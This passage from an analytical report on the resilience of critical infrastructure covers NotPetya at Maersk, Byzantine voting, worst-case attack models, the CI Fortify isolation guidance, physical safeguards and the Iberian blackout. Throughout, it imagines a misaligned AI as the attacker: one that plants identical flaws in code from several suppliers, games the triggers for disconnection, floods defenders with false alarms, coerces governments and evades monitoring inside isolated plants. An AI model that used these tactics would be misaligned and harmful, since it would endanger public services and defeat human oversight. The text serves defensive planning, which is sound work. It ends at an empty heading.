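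Voting still helped a good deal, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three. But the worst groups failed on 419 inputs, because a cluster of versions shared that many errors. Under random use, 419 in a million is a failure rate of 0.04%. An attacker who has tried the same models beforehand can pick one of the 419 and be sure the group will fail.

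Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five versions raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five versions came from the same model, the vote achieved 24% of the gain expected from independent failures. Using a mix of models helped, but prompting for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, which attackers tend to try first.

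These results are somewhat encouraging. Nogueira and colleagues tested models well behind today's best, and the stronger models they tested shared fewer failures with other models. Almeida and colleagues also paired AI-written programs with human-written ones from before AI coding tools were common, and found that diversity could improve reliability, although the gain depended on the task, the language and the settings.

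All three experiments count wrong answers rather than flaws that let an intruder in. They also don't measure whether the software in use is becoming more alike. That depends on how many suppliers rely on the same few models, which a utility that buys from three vendors may not know. None of the experiments covers the possibility that a misaligned AI helped write all three products and deliberately put the same weakness in each.

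### NotPetya at Maersk

On 27 June 2017 the Danish shipping company Maersk lost most of its Windows computers to NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at companies that did business with Ukraine. Maersk, which had some 16,500 servers and 65,000 user devices, relied on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for recording who may log in to what. About 150 servers, called domain controllers, each kept a copy of the directory synchronised with the others. This protects well against a fire or a broken disk, because an office that loses its server can fetch the directory from another one.

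NotPetya spread partly through a flaw in an old Windows file-sharing protocol (Columbia SIPA case study, 2022). It also collected login credentials from infected machines and used them to run itself on others through an ordinary administration tool. This worked even on fully patched computers because the tool was doing what it was designed to do, according to an explanation quoted in ISACA's *Petya/NotPetya*. A Maersk insider quoted by the security site Sekurak thought that faster patching and a divided network would have helped, but considered the fundamental failure to be the management of privileged access, meaning who holds administrator rights and how far those rights reach.

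Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports the account of Adam Banks, the company's head of information security at the time. He ordered a shutdown of the whole network, which took six to eight hours. Of 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office, eight still worked. The internet phones were dead. Linux machines, mainframes and the main storage were unaffected, so the company still had backups of its data, but the index to them was on an infected server. Microsoft broke the encryption, but only one device at a time, which was too slow to be useful.

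The attack destroyed all the online copies of the directory at once. One copy survived because a power cut had already taken its server offline. Banks places that server in Lagos, as does Andy Powell, another Maersk security chief, in Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history* and BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* put it in Ghana, and the BTW Media article warns that the story doesn't come from an official forensic report. A local administrator removed the hard drive, and Banks says the corporate jet collected both the administrator and the drive. He estimates that the drive saved up to four weeks.

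Maersk's chair later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, but Banks says the business took three months to come fully back online. Maersk reported a loss of $250 million to $300 million, but Banks puts the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million.

Maersk's 150 copies, spread over several continents, gave little more protection against NotPetya than one would have, because the same administrator credentials worked on all of them. It did help that some machines ran other operating systems and that one server was switched off, though Maersk had not planned for that server to be off. Graham Cluley's *The inside story of the Maersk NotPetya ransomware attack* introduces an account by Gavin Ashton, who worked in Maersk's IT security. Ashton argues that one attack will inevitably get through and that a company needs a solid plan for that day.

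Maersk's recovery also relied heavily on people outside the company. Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 extra staff, and firms that NotPetya had not hit lent their cloud engineers. If the attack had hit those firms as hard, Maersk would have had only its own 2,000 staff.

### Copies out of the attacker's reach

NotPetya missed a server in West Africa because the power was out. A capable AI that had studied the network would detect that the server was off, and it could wait a day or two for the power to return. It could also alter the directory weeks before the visible attack, for example by adding its own administrator account. Restoring the directory from the rescued drive would then have restored the intruder's access too.

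An offline copy protects only against damage done after someone disconnects it. If an intruder hides for 90 days and a company overwrites its offline copies every 30 days, every copy will contain the intruder's changes. Keeping some copies for a year costs little in storage, but an older copy is missing more work. Staff also have to check copies on equipment the attacker hasn't touched, because plugging a backup drive into an infected network exposes it to the attacker.

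Distance between sites protects well against fires, floods and bombs, and against an AI that has to send people or machines to do the damage, but not against an attack over a network that links them. To protect two control centres from the same software attack, their owner has to give them different administrators, update services and suppliers, and preferably different sources of electricity. These differences all make daily work more awkward, so companies tend to remove them.

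Hiding a copy has the same weakness as hiding a stockpile, since the attacker may find its location in someone's records.

### Voting among members that may be corrupt

A spare control centre doesn't help if the attacker controls the main one and sends orders that look genuine. The remedy is to let no centre act alone. Computer scientists have studied this problem since around 1980 under the name Byzantine fault tolerance. A "Byzantine" member of a group may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to other members. The standard result is that a group can reach agreement despite f Byzantine members if it has at least 3f + 1 members, so a group of four can tolerate one Byzantine member and a group of seven can tolerate two.

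A group of n members can tolerate f traitors only if n is greater than 3f. Up to f members may never answer, so the others have to decide once they have n − f replies. But the silent members may be honest ones with slow connections, and all f traitors may be among those who replied. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which have to outnumber f false ones. Smaller groups can be enough under extra assumptions, such as a guaranteed limit on how late a message can arrive, but an attacker who controls the network can break that guarantee by delaying messages.

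The guarantee depends on no more than f members being corrupt. The table gives the probability that more than f are corrupt if an attacker has a 10% or a 40% chance of corrupting each member, independently of the others.

| Members | Corrupt members tolerated | Group fails at 10% each | Group fails at 40% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 40% |
| 4 | 1 | 5% | 52% |
| 7 | 2 | 3% | 58% |
| 10 | 3 | 1% | 62% |

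Against the weaker attacker, the group gets safer as it grows. Against the stronger one, the group is less safe than a single machine and gets less safe as it grows, because the attacker can expect to corrupt more than a third of the members. If all the members run the same software, one exploit corrupts them all, however many there are. Voting therefore makes good defences better, but it can't make up for members that are easy to corrupt. The same arithmetic applies when the members are people who must approve an order.

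Agreement is also not the same as truth. Four honest centres that read the same falsified sensor will agree on the wrong order.

### Testing a design against the best attack

Engineers commonly call a power grid secure if it can lose any one component and still meet demand. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, reject that as a test against terrorists, who can choose several components at once. They propose to compute the worst attack instead. In their fullest model the defender chooses what to protect, the attacker sees this and chooses what to destroy, and the defender then runs what is left as well as possible:

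minimum over defences of [ maximum over attacks of ( minimum over ways of running the system of cost ) ]

The innermost step accounts for harm tolerance, because it measures the damage only after operators have rerouted power or oil around the loss. The attacker in the model knows the system perfectly and makes the best possible use of that knowledge. Brown and colleagues defend this assumption as prudent, because a less well-informed attacker can only do less harm, and because their student teams often found everything they needed to plan a devastating attack in public sources.

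In a small test grid with 69 power lines, for example, the attacker can cut four lines and the defender can protect eight. Without protection, the worst attack costs about $915,000 an hour in unmet demand. A planner might sensibly protect the four lines cut in that attack and then choose the best four others, which reduces the cost of the worst attack to $538,000. The optimal plan protects only two of the original four and reduces it to $421,000. The first plan does worse because the attacker sees the defences and changes targets.

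In a model of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve in Louisiana, an attacker can stop all the oil by destroying two components, the storage sites. If the defender protects a connected backbone of components, the attacker has to destroy at least seven others to cut output below half. The extra pipelines are useless as spares while the storage sites are unprotected, because all the oil starts there.

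Brown and colleagues also tested hidden defences on a stretch of the Mexican border near Yuma, Arizona. Patrols and sensors that an infiltrator could see raised the chance of detection from 4% to at most 11%, while one hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%. They warn that infiltrators would eventually discover the hidden defences. Choosing locations at random makes the surprise last longer. Suppose a utility keeps its spare transformers at one of ten sites and moves them each month to a site drawn at random. An attacker who knows this procedure and can hit two sites has a 20% chance of destroying the transformers. That chance rises to 100% if the attacker can read the result of the draw.

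If the attacker is a misaligned AI, the weakest assumption in these models is the limit on the number of attacks. Brown and colleagues doubt that terrorists could strike more than ten substations in a region simultaneously, which is reasonable for people with explosives. But an exploit that works on one maker's relays may work on all of them with little extra effort. Planners can adapt the method by treating each shared product, administrator account or supplier as a single target whose loss disables everything that relies on it. The worst attack then often needs only one target, and the computation identifies which one to split up first. The method can't account for a shared weakness that nobody has noticed, and a more capable attacker is more likely to find one.

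The measure of damage that planners use also has to match what the attacker wants. An AI that needs six hours of confusion won't choose the attack that causes the largest financial loss. To find the attack it would choose, planners would have to measure damage in something like the hours an emergency occupies the people who would otherwise be watching the AI, instead of in dollars.

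## Running vital services cut off from other networks

Plants connected to outside networks share a weakness that staff can remove by unplugging the connection. If a plant keeps working without it, an attacker who can act only over networks loses most of its ability to affect the plant. But many plants now depend on the connection.

### How plants came to depend on outside networks

The operational technology of a water plant includes sensors that measure things such as pressure and chlorine, screens on which operators watch the process, and programmable logic controllers, the small rugged computers that start pumps and open valves. The basic control loop is local, so a controller that keeps the water in a tank between two levels needs a sensor, a pump and electricity but not an internet connection.

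Utilities added network connections largely to save labour. One operator can watch twenty remote sites from a desk, and a vendor's engineer can fix a fault without travelling. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

Plants and offices also began to share equipment. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, they commonly share network switches, data storage, backup services, login directories and the source that keeps their clocks correct. Sharing is cheaper, but a failure in the office can then stop the plant. If an attack like the one on Maersk destroys the office login directory, operators who log in through it may lose access to their screens.

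An attacker may be able to stop a vital service without reaching the systems that run it. In 2021 criminals broke into the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut down all 8,850 kilometres of pipe as a precaution, and the East Coast had fuel shortages for a week. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify*, guidance from October 2025, cites the case as evidence that office and operational systems depend closely on each other.

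### Isolation and physical separation

Isolation means disconnecting vital systems from all other networks while they keep delivering a service. The directorate distinguishes it from physical separation, a design in which a plant's network shares no active equipment, such as switches, routers or computers, with any other network. A plant with its own switches is physically separate, but it can't isolate if it has to shut down an hour after losing contact with its vendor. Full physical isolation requires separation first, because staff can't physically disconnect the plant from the office network if both rely on the same switch.

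Many companies divide their networks with software instead. A virtual local area network, for example, makes one physical switch behave like several. The Australian Signals Directorate considers such controls "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a stopgap, since an intruder who takes over the switch can remove the division.

Physical isolation matters even more against a very capable AI, because any software barrier may contain a flaw and a better attacker is more likely to find it. An unplugged cable has no flaw that anyone can exploit remotely, so isolation is one of the few defences that barely weaken as attackers improve. But staff have to find every connection. The hacked controllers in Plymouth, Minnesota, were on a cellular network, which is easy to leave off a wiring diagram.

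Pipelines and power grids are harder to isolate than a single plant because their parts are far apart and have to communicate. The directorate recommends fibre-optic strands that carry only vital traffic or, where a company must use a telecoms carrier, strong encryption designed for a hostile carrier. Encryption stops an attacker inside the carrier from reading or forging messages, but the attacker can still cut the link, so the company also needs a plan for running each site without it.

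### CI Fortify

Australia's original guidance called for infrastructure operators to be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and to be able to rebuild those systems completely.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its own version in May 2026, asking operators to prepare for weeks to months of isolation. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, operators should assume that telecoms, internet, vendors and upstream suppliers may be unreliable and that attackers may already have some access to operational technology. DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026) reports that Matthew Rogers, who leads CISA's work on industrial control systems, said the programme is about what to do when cybersecurity fails. The programme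 is therefore an unusually clear case of a government adopting harm tolerance.

The joint guidance that Australia and its partners published on 28 July 2026 turns the aim into six steps:

1. The operator identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service.
2. It identifies critical customers, such as military sites and emergency services, and sets a target for what they need, for instance in megawatts or gallons a day.
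3. It groups equipment by how critical and how exposed it is.
4. It records every connection to the vital systems, including vendors' remote access, cloud services and other utilities.
5. It builds points at which staff can break those connections, and gives the plant its own versions of the services it used to share.
6. It writes an isolation plan, tests it and keeps a copy on paper.

The second step makes the others more affordable, because a utility needs less equipment and fewer people if it has to keep supplying hospitals and households but not car washes and golf courses. The last step, testing, is easy to do badly. The directorate advises operators to test all vital systems together, because a test of one system may miss its dependence on another.

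The guidance includes a fictitious electricity transmission company that disconnects in five stages as the threat grows. It first stops remote workers from reaching the control systems. In the second stage, it also cuts off access from its own offices, so staff can use the control systems only at the equipment itself. The company then cuts every connection between operational technology and its other networks. Data that used to flow automatically, such as meter readings for billing, must then be moved by hand or delayed.

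In the fourth stage, the company removes lower-priority links to the control systems of other organisations, such as neighbouring utilities. In the fifth, it cuts the remaining links and runs its vital systems in isolation. This stage is the most dangerous for the service, because a transmission company has to coordinate with power stations and neighbouring grids, and its staff must now do so without any automatic exchange of data.

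Disconnecting in stages is sensible against an attacker people can see approaching. A company defines in advance what will trigger each stage, and the early stages cause little disruption. But a misaligned AI that has read the triggers can avoid setting them off until it is ready, or set them off on purpose. If suspicious traffic at fifty utilities makes them all disconnect, the AI can force them into months of manual work without damaging anything.

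### What isolation costs

Manual work is the largest burden. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A utility that needs someone at each of twenty remote sites would therefore need 84 people, plus cover for holidays and illness. Normally, about five people staff a single desk that monitors all twenty sites. Crews that drive from site to site reduce the number of people needed, and large tanks allow longer gaps between visits, but a utility still can't hire and train dozens of operators in the week it disconnects.

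The directorate names three further risks. Isolated systems miss security patches, outside experts can no longer monitor them, and staff have to carry data in on USB sticks and other removable media, which may be infected. The computers that check those media for malicious code may not get updates either. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is the usual warning because, according to most accounts, it entered the plant on a USB stick.

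Missing patches matter less while a plant is isolated, because remote attackers can't reach the flaws. They become dangerous when the plant reconnects, since it may be three months behind on patches at a time when AI is finding thousands of flaws. A data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction, can ease the visibility problem by sending readings out to experts without letting commands in. The directorate warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations, for instance by blocking replies that some equipment waits for.

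Australia's three-month target is also a guess about how long the danger will last. An AI hiding on scattered computers may keep attacking after states or criminals would have stopped or run out of money. In the Washington war game, players needed a few months just to lock everything down, which would have taken most or all of those three months. A utility facing such an AI might have to stay isolated until someone has replaced or cleaned everything it wants to reconnect to.

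### When the attacker is already inside

Isolation works best if staff disconnect before the attacker gets in. CISA believes it is too late for that in some places, where adversaries have already embedded themselves in critical systems and telecoms networks, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict*.

Disconnecting a network still hinders an intruder whose program is already inside, because the intruder can no longer send new instructions or see what the program is doing. The intruder has to prepare everything in advance, as attackers did with Industroyer 2, which they aimed at a Ukrainian substation in 2022. They had written exact values for that substation into the program. A capable AI could do the same for many sites at once, and it could set each program to act when its outside connection disappears, so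 that isolating the network would trigger the attack.

The Australian Signals Directorate treats rebuilding as a second target, not as a fallback for careless operators. It tells operators to keep tested, known-good copies of firmware (the built-in software of a device), configurations and processes offline. They should also decide which spare equipment they need and store it where they can reach it quickly. Copies need testing because a backup that nobody has ever restored may be incomplete. It is harder to know that a copy is good, because the intruder may have arrived before the oldest one was made, and any flaw that the manufacturer shipped with the device will be in every copy.

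Rebuilding also takes people, and many operators rely on the same ones. The directorate expects utilities to compete in a crisis for vendors, incident responders, fuel and chemicals. Suppose a region has ten crews that can each rebuild a plant in three days. If an attack hits 30 plants, the crews finish in nine days. If it hits 300, they need 90 days. An attacker that can hit 300 plants with little more effort than 30 therefore gains a great deal from doing so. Utilities whose own staff can do the rebuilding are much less exposed to these delays.

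### Ruling out the worst results physically

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, which assumes that a skilled attacker will get in. Engineers first choose the few events that the owner could not bear, such as the loss of equipment that takes a year to replace. They then trace every system, supplier and person that each event depends on and work out how an attacker would cause it. Finally, they change the design so that the attack can't succeed, preferably by means that don't rely on software.

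For example, suppose a water plant normally doses chlorine at 2 milligrams per litre. If the pump can physically deliver at most twice its usual rate, no command can raise the dose above 4 milligrams per litre at normal flow. But an attacker who also controls the main valves could cut the water flow to a tenth, and the same pump would then produce 40 milligrams per litre. The engineers would have to prevent this too, perhaps with a dosing pump driven by the water flow itself. An attacker could still switch the pump off, so the engineers would also want something that stops untreated water from leaving the plant.

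Safety systems that run on software can't be the last line of defence, because attackers target them too. In 2017, the Triton malware targeted the systems that protect human life at a Saudi petrochemical plant. A spring-loaded relief valve avoids this risk because it opens at a fixed pressure without any software.

Operators already have some physical safeguards and only need to use them. In a July advisory, the FBI (2026) and other US agencies told owners of Rockwell Automation controllers to turn the physical mode switch to its "run" position. This prevents anyone from reprogramming the controller over a network, though the controller may still accept ordinary commands. Turning the switch takes seconds, but someone has to go to each controller to do it.

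The method has two weaknesses that a misaligned AI could exploit. Engineers have to think of the worst combinations before the attacker does, as the chlorine example shows. And a physical limit protects only against remote commands, so an AI could persuade or pay a technician to turn the switch back. But the attacker would need a person at each site, which is slower and easier to notice than sending the same command to a thousand controllers.

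### How ready operators are

The Minnesota attack of 26 and 27 July was a fair test of whether small utilities can work by hand. The state's IT agency knew of no city that had asked residents to change how they used water (Vicens, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*, Reuters, 2026). The campaign reached seven states, according to *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states* (Shea, 2026). Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, and an official there said all nine were operating safely (*FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*, Scripps News, 2026).

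This is good news about short outages but much weaker evidence about three months of isolation, because Braham's crew had to cope for only a couple of hours and could reach a backup and outside help. The attackers also used simple methods, and more sophisticated ones are arriving. In August, US agencies warned of "an active threat" from unidentified hackers who were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

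CISA published a harder test the same month. Its red team, a group that attacks organisations with their permission, targeted a water utility and a government body at the same time. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that three employees at the utility clicked on a malicious link, and defenders quarantined their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The government body received alerts but didn't act on them, partly because thousands of false alarms had buried them.

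CISA then had insiders at the utility give its team the access it would have gained undetected. The team took full control of the office network and reached a computer in the buffer zone between the office and the plant, where defenders detected it again and cut it off. So the utility stopped a real intrusion at the edge of its operational technology, which is roughly what the third stage of the fictitious company's plan is for. But both organisations had volunteered, and utilities that ask for such a test are probably better prepared than most. Twenty minutes may also be too long against an AI that can move through a network much faster than a human team, and the AI could produce the thousands of false alarms itself.

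Free help for weaker utilities is shrinking. In September, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had decided to end six of its free security assessments. Tatyana Bolton, executive director of the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, blamed severe budget cuts. Her group's report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, and argues that keeping operations going should be a central aim of American AI security policy. Companies that sell security for operational technology would gain from much of this, but the gap it describes is real, since a town of 1,700 people can't easily pay for separate switches, spare controllers and enough operators to run everything by hand.

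### When the plant itself runs on AI

According to OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things*, operators already use AI for tasks such as analysing control-system data and balancing electrical load in real time, and have recently begun using several AI agents at once to support decisions. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually and leave people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. They see a repeat of the 1990s with higher stakes, and want safeguards in place before changes become too expensive to undo. AI in turn depends on power, water and telecoms.

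If a plant relies on AI, the effect of isolating it depends on where the AI runs. If the AI runs in a distant data centre, disconnecting the plant removes it, and people have to take over work they may no longer know how to do. In the RAND commentary *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price (2026) warns that training and career paths for essential jobs could collapse if employers assume that permanent automation is close. A utility might then be able to disconnect its plant but have nobody who can run it without the AI.

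If the AI runs on computers inside the plant, it stays available when the plant is cut off and might make isolation easier by doing the work of those 84 operators. This is a serious argument for local AI, particularly in small towns, but it only helps if the model is trustworthy and can cope with a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems built for ordinary uncertainty struggle with cascading failures that go beyond the assumptions they were trained on. They propose limiting autonomy based on how complex the task is and how severe a mistake would be.

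A misaligned model inside the plant is worse than an unreliable one, because isolation would leave it connected to the equipment while preventing outside experts from monitoring it. Even if the model is sound, an intruder could leave a smaller AI on its hardware that adapts after the plant is disconnected, whereas an ordinary controller has room only for a fixed program. For isolation to remain useful, utilities therefore need a way to run vital equipment with the AI switched off, and staff who practise doing so.

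### What the attacker loses

Isolation most weakens an attacker that relies on remote destruction. The attacker can't reach a plant that disconnects in time, and even if the plant doesn't, physical limits can rule out the worst results. To do lasting damage, the AI would need people or machines on site, or would have to install its programs before the plant disconnected.

A government can refuse an AI that threatens to turn off the water if it knows that the waterworks can disconnect from other networks and keep running. It can't be nearly as confident if the AI may have been inside the waterworks' systems for a year, and the AI can claim this whether or not it is true. Fast, rehearsed rebuilding is the better answer to that threat because it works without anyone having to prove that the systems were uncompromised.

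Isolation may do more harm than good if the attacker wants to cause confusion. An AI could use a false alarm to get thousands of plants disconnected, which would occupy engineers, security staff and officials for weeks. But when services can run without outside networks, shutdown measures are more bearable and so easier to order. Water plants would still need electricity, and backup generators work only while they have fuel.

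## Power grids that can split into islands and restart

A hospital or an isolated water plant running on a backup generator needs operators to restore grid power before its fuel runs out. Operators can often repair a local fault in hours. Restarting a dead national grid is harder, because most power stations need electricity to start generating it. A coal plant, for example, has to run conveyors, pumps and fans before it can produce any power.

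### Why a grid fails as a whole

A grid stores almost no electricity, so generators have to supply what customers use at every moment. The large rotating generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which in Europe is 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). If customers draw more power than the power stations supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

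Grid frequency can fall within seconds of losing generation. Suppose the machines on a grid can supply 30 GW, and their rotating parts store four seconds' worth of that output, or 120 gigajoules. If 3 GW of generation disappears, the rotating parts lose 3 gigajoules a second. Slowing from 50 to 49 Hz releases about 4% of their energy, or 4.8 gigajoules, so the frequency reaches 49 Hz in about 1.6 seconds unless other plants add power.

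When the frequency falls to around 49 Hz, European grids start to disconnect some customers automatically to keep the rest supplied, which is called load shedding. If the frequency keeps falling, power stations disconnect too, because running far from their design speed can damage them. Each station that disconnects deepens the shortage and makes it more likely that another will follow. Transmission lines can fail in a similar chain, since an overloaded line switches off and its load moves to neighbouring lines.

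The protective equipment that spreads a blackout also usually prevents damage to the machines, so operators can hope to restart the grid in hours. An attack that destroys equipment is therefore much worse than one that only switches it off.

### Running part of the grid alone

Islanding means running part of a grid on its own generation, separated from the rest. When mainland Spain lost power on 28 April 2025, the Balearic Islands lost their link to the mainland but kept running on local power stations, according to *Zero power on the grid. Now what?*, Ortiz Noval's account from inside the distribution company e-distribución.

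To run on local generation, an island needs at least one source that sets its own frequency for the others to follow, such as a rotating generator or a "grid-forming" inverter, usually backed by a battery. Most solar inverters, the devices that turn a panel's output into alternating current, copy the grid's frequency and switch off when it disappears, partly so that they don't electrify lines that repair crews believe are dead. A town with many solar panels may therefore lose power in a blackout even on a sunny day.

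Supply also has to match demand inside the island. Suppose a town uses 40 MW and has a local plant that can supply 10 MW. If the town separates from the grid with every customer still connected, it is 30 MW short. With the same four seconds of stored energy, the plant's frequency falls by 1 Hz in about a twentieth of a second, faster than load shedding normally acts. To survive, the town has to drop three quarters of its demand as it separates, so someone must decide beforehand which quarter to keep.

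That decision depends partly on the wiring, because switches disconnect whole lines and the hospital's line may also supply a shopping centre. Suppose engineers have separated the hospital, the waterworks and the telephone exchange from other customers, and the three together need 4 MW. The remaining 6 MW can go to the other customers in turn. They normally use 36 MW, so each gets power for about four hours a day. That may keep a freezer cold, but it won't heat a home in January. In practice they would get less, because operators need some spare capacity, and fridges and heaters that have been off for hours all start together when the power returns.

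A microgrid is a local network built to disconnect routinely from the main grid with a switch and run on its own generation and controls. A hospital campus or a military base can have one. A microgrid protects its users very well while its fuel, sunshine or batteries last, but it usually has little power to spare for anyone else.

### Restarting from nothing

A black start means restarting a dead grid without outside electricity. It begins with a generating unit that can start itself. Hydroelectric plants are good at this because a battery or a small diesel generator is enough to open their gates. Operators first divide the dead grid by opening switches, so the unit doesn't have to supply a whole city at once. They then energise a chain of lines, called a crank path, to another power station, which uses the electricity to start its own pumps and fans.

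The growing island needs customers as well as generators, because large plants can't run steadily at very low output. But if operators connect too many customers at once, the frequency drops and the island collapses. Some operators limit each addition to about 5% of the generating capacity running at the time. In Portugal in 2025, the first additions were about 5 MW, followed by additions of 10 and 30 MW, according to INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute. Ortiz Noval reports early steps of 25 or 50 MW in Spain.

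These limits explain much of the delay. If an island's capacity grows by 5% at each step, it needs 84 steps to get from 100 MW to 5,900 MW, which is what Portuguese customers were using when their grid failed. At five minutes a step, that takes seven hours, even if nothing goes wrong.

Operators save time by building up several islands at once and joining them later. Before they close the switch between two islands, they must match the frequency and voltage on both sides and wait until their voltage waves line up. Connecting islands that are out of step can shut both down or damage generators.

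All of this works from large power stations down to customers, so it depends on the main transmission lines being intact. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025), a review of the research, describes how local networks can instead restart from their own solar panels, batteries and small generators, then join up. That would help if an attacker had damaged a country's main lines. However, such networks have few heavy rotating machines to slow a change in frequency, so a disturbance can more easily shut them down.

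### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost their entire mainland grids, and about 50 million people lost power. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from a panel convened by the European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E, blames a combination of technical weaknesses. The blackout was not caused by an attack. A Spanish judge looked into possible sabotage, but *Blackout and system restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) reports that investigators had no evidence of it at the time.

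The trouble began with excessive voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains this in terms of reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one can produce it.

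In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, which left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power only in proportion to their output. When a plant disconnected because of high voltage, it stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines even more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

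Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* recounts the sequence of events given in the final report. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and another 928 MW disconnected in the next two seconds. Including smaller losses, the total exceeded 2.5 GW. The last link to France stopped at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected and less than 90 seconds after the final rise in voltage began.

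Automatic load shedding worked as intended but could not save the grid. It was designed for a shortage of power, and disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. A hostile AI could look for other failures that the standard defences don't cover and trigger one deliberately.

Portugal's experience suggests that adding remote control may not be enough to prevent such a collapse. *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Morão, 2026) reports that Portuguese solar plants above 1 MW received voltage instructions in real time, whereas Spain's grid operator emailed instructions that took a few days to implement. No Portuguese generator disconnected while Spain's voltage was climbing, but Portugal still lost power because its grid was connected to Spain's and the frequency collapsed on both sides of the border.

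Morão recommends giving Spain's operator similar real-time control. That would have helped in 2025, but an attacker who took over the control centre could use it to send harmful instructions to thousands of plants. The panel also recommends that plants adjust automatically to the voltage they measure on site. This is the better remedy against a capable AI, as long as nobody can change the settings remotely.

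### How Spain and Portugal came back

ENTSO-E (2025) published a chronology of the restart within two weeks. The table adds the number of Spanish islands to that chronology, using Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), a trade summary of the panel's interim report. It also adds the recovery of demand, using figures from Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator. Times are in Spanish local time.

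| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Both grids collapse |
| 12:44 | First line from France is live again |
| 13:04 | Link with Morocco is live again |
| By 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants begin black starts |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants succeed after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | First line from Spain to Portugal is live again |
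| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 07:00 | Spain has 99.95% of demand back |

Restoring the transmission grids took just under 12 hours in Portugal and about 15.5 hours in Spain. Some customers waited longer. According to Ortiz Noval, 99% of supply in e-distribución's area had been restored by 11:00 the next morning.

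The recovery was quick for a large blackout, but much of it depended on neighbours. Spain had power from France 11 minutes after the collapse. Restarts from local plants failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, according to Power Magazine, so operators brought in power from neighbouring areas. Of Portugal's two restart plants, the Castelo de Bode dam took more than three and a half hours to get going and the gas-fired Tapada do Outeiro took almost five. An AI that blacked out France and Morocco at the same time would have removed the help that Spain used first.

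The restart also showed why it helps to divide the work. The south lost power again and had to start over, but Aragon and Catalonia kept their progress. Aragon had restored power to all its customers by 1:39, and Catalonia was back to normal at 3:01.

Some causes of delay are fairly cheap to fix. Black-start units failed to start, voice communications broke down at distributors and generators, and solar plants that operators couldn't control destabilized the newly formed islands. The panel recommends realistic black-start and island tests every three years, joint training, and communications that can run for at least 24 hours without public networks. These recommendations are voluntary. Portugal decided to keep Tapada do Outeiro available for black starts until at least 2030 and to add the capability at two or more other sites.

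Twelve hours without power was too long for some people. A 77-year-old Portuguese woman who depended on a ventilator at home died after its battery ran out, according to the broadcaster RTP. In Galicia, three members of one family died of carbon monoxide poisoning, apparently from a faulty generator.

### When someone attacks the restart

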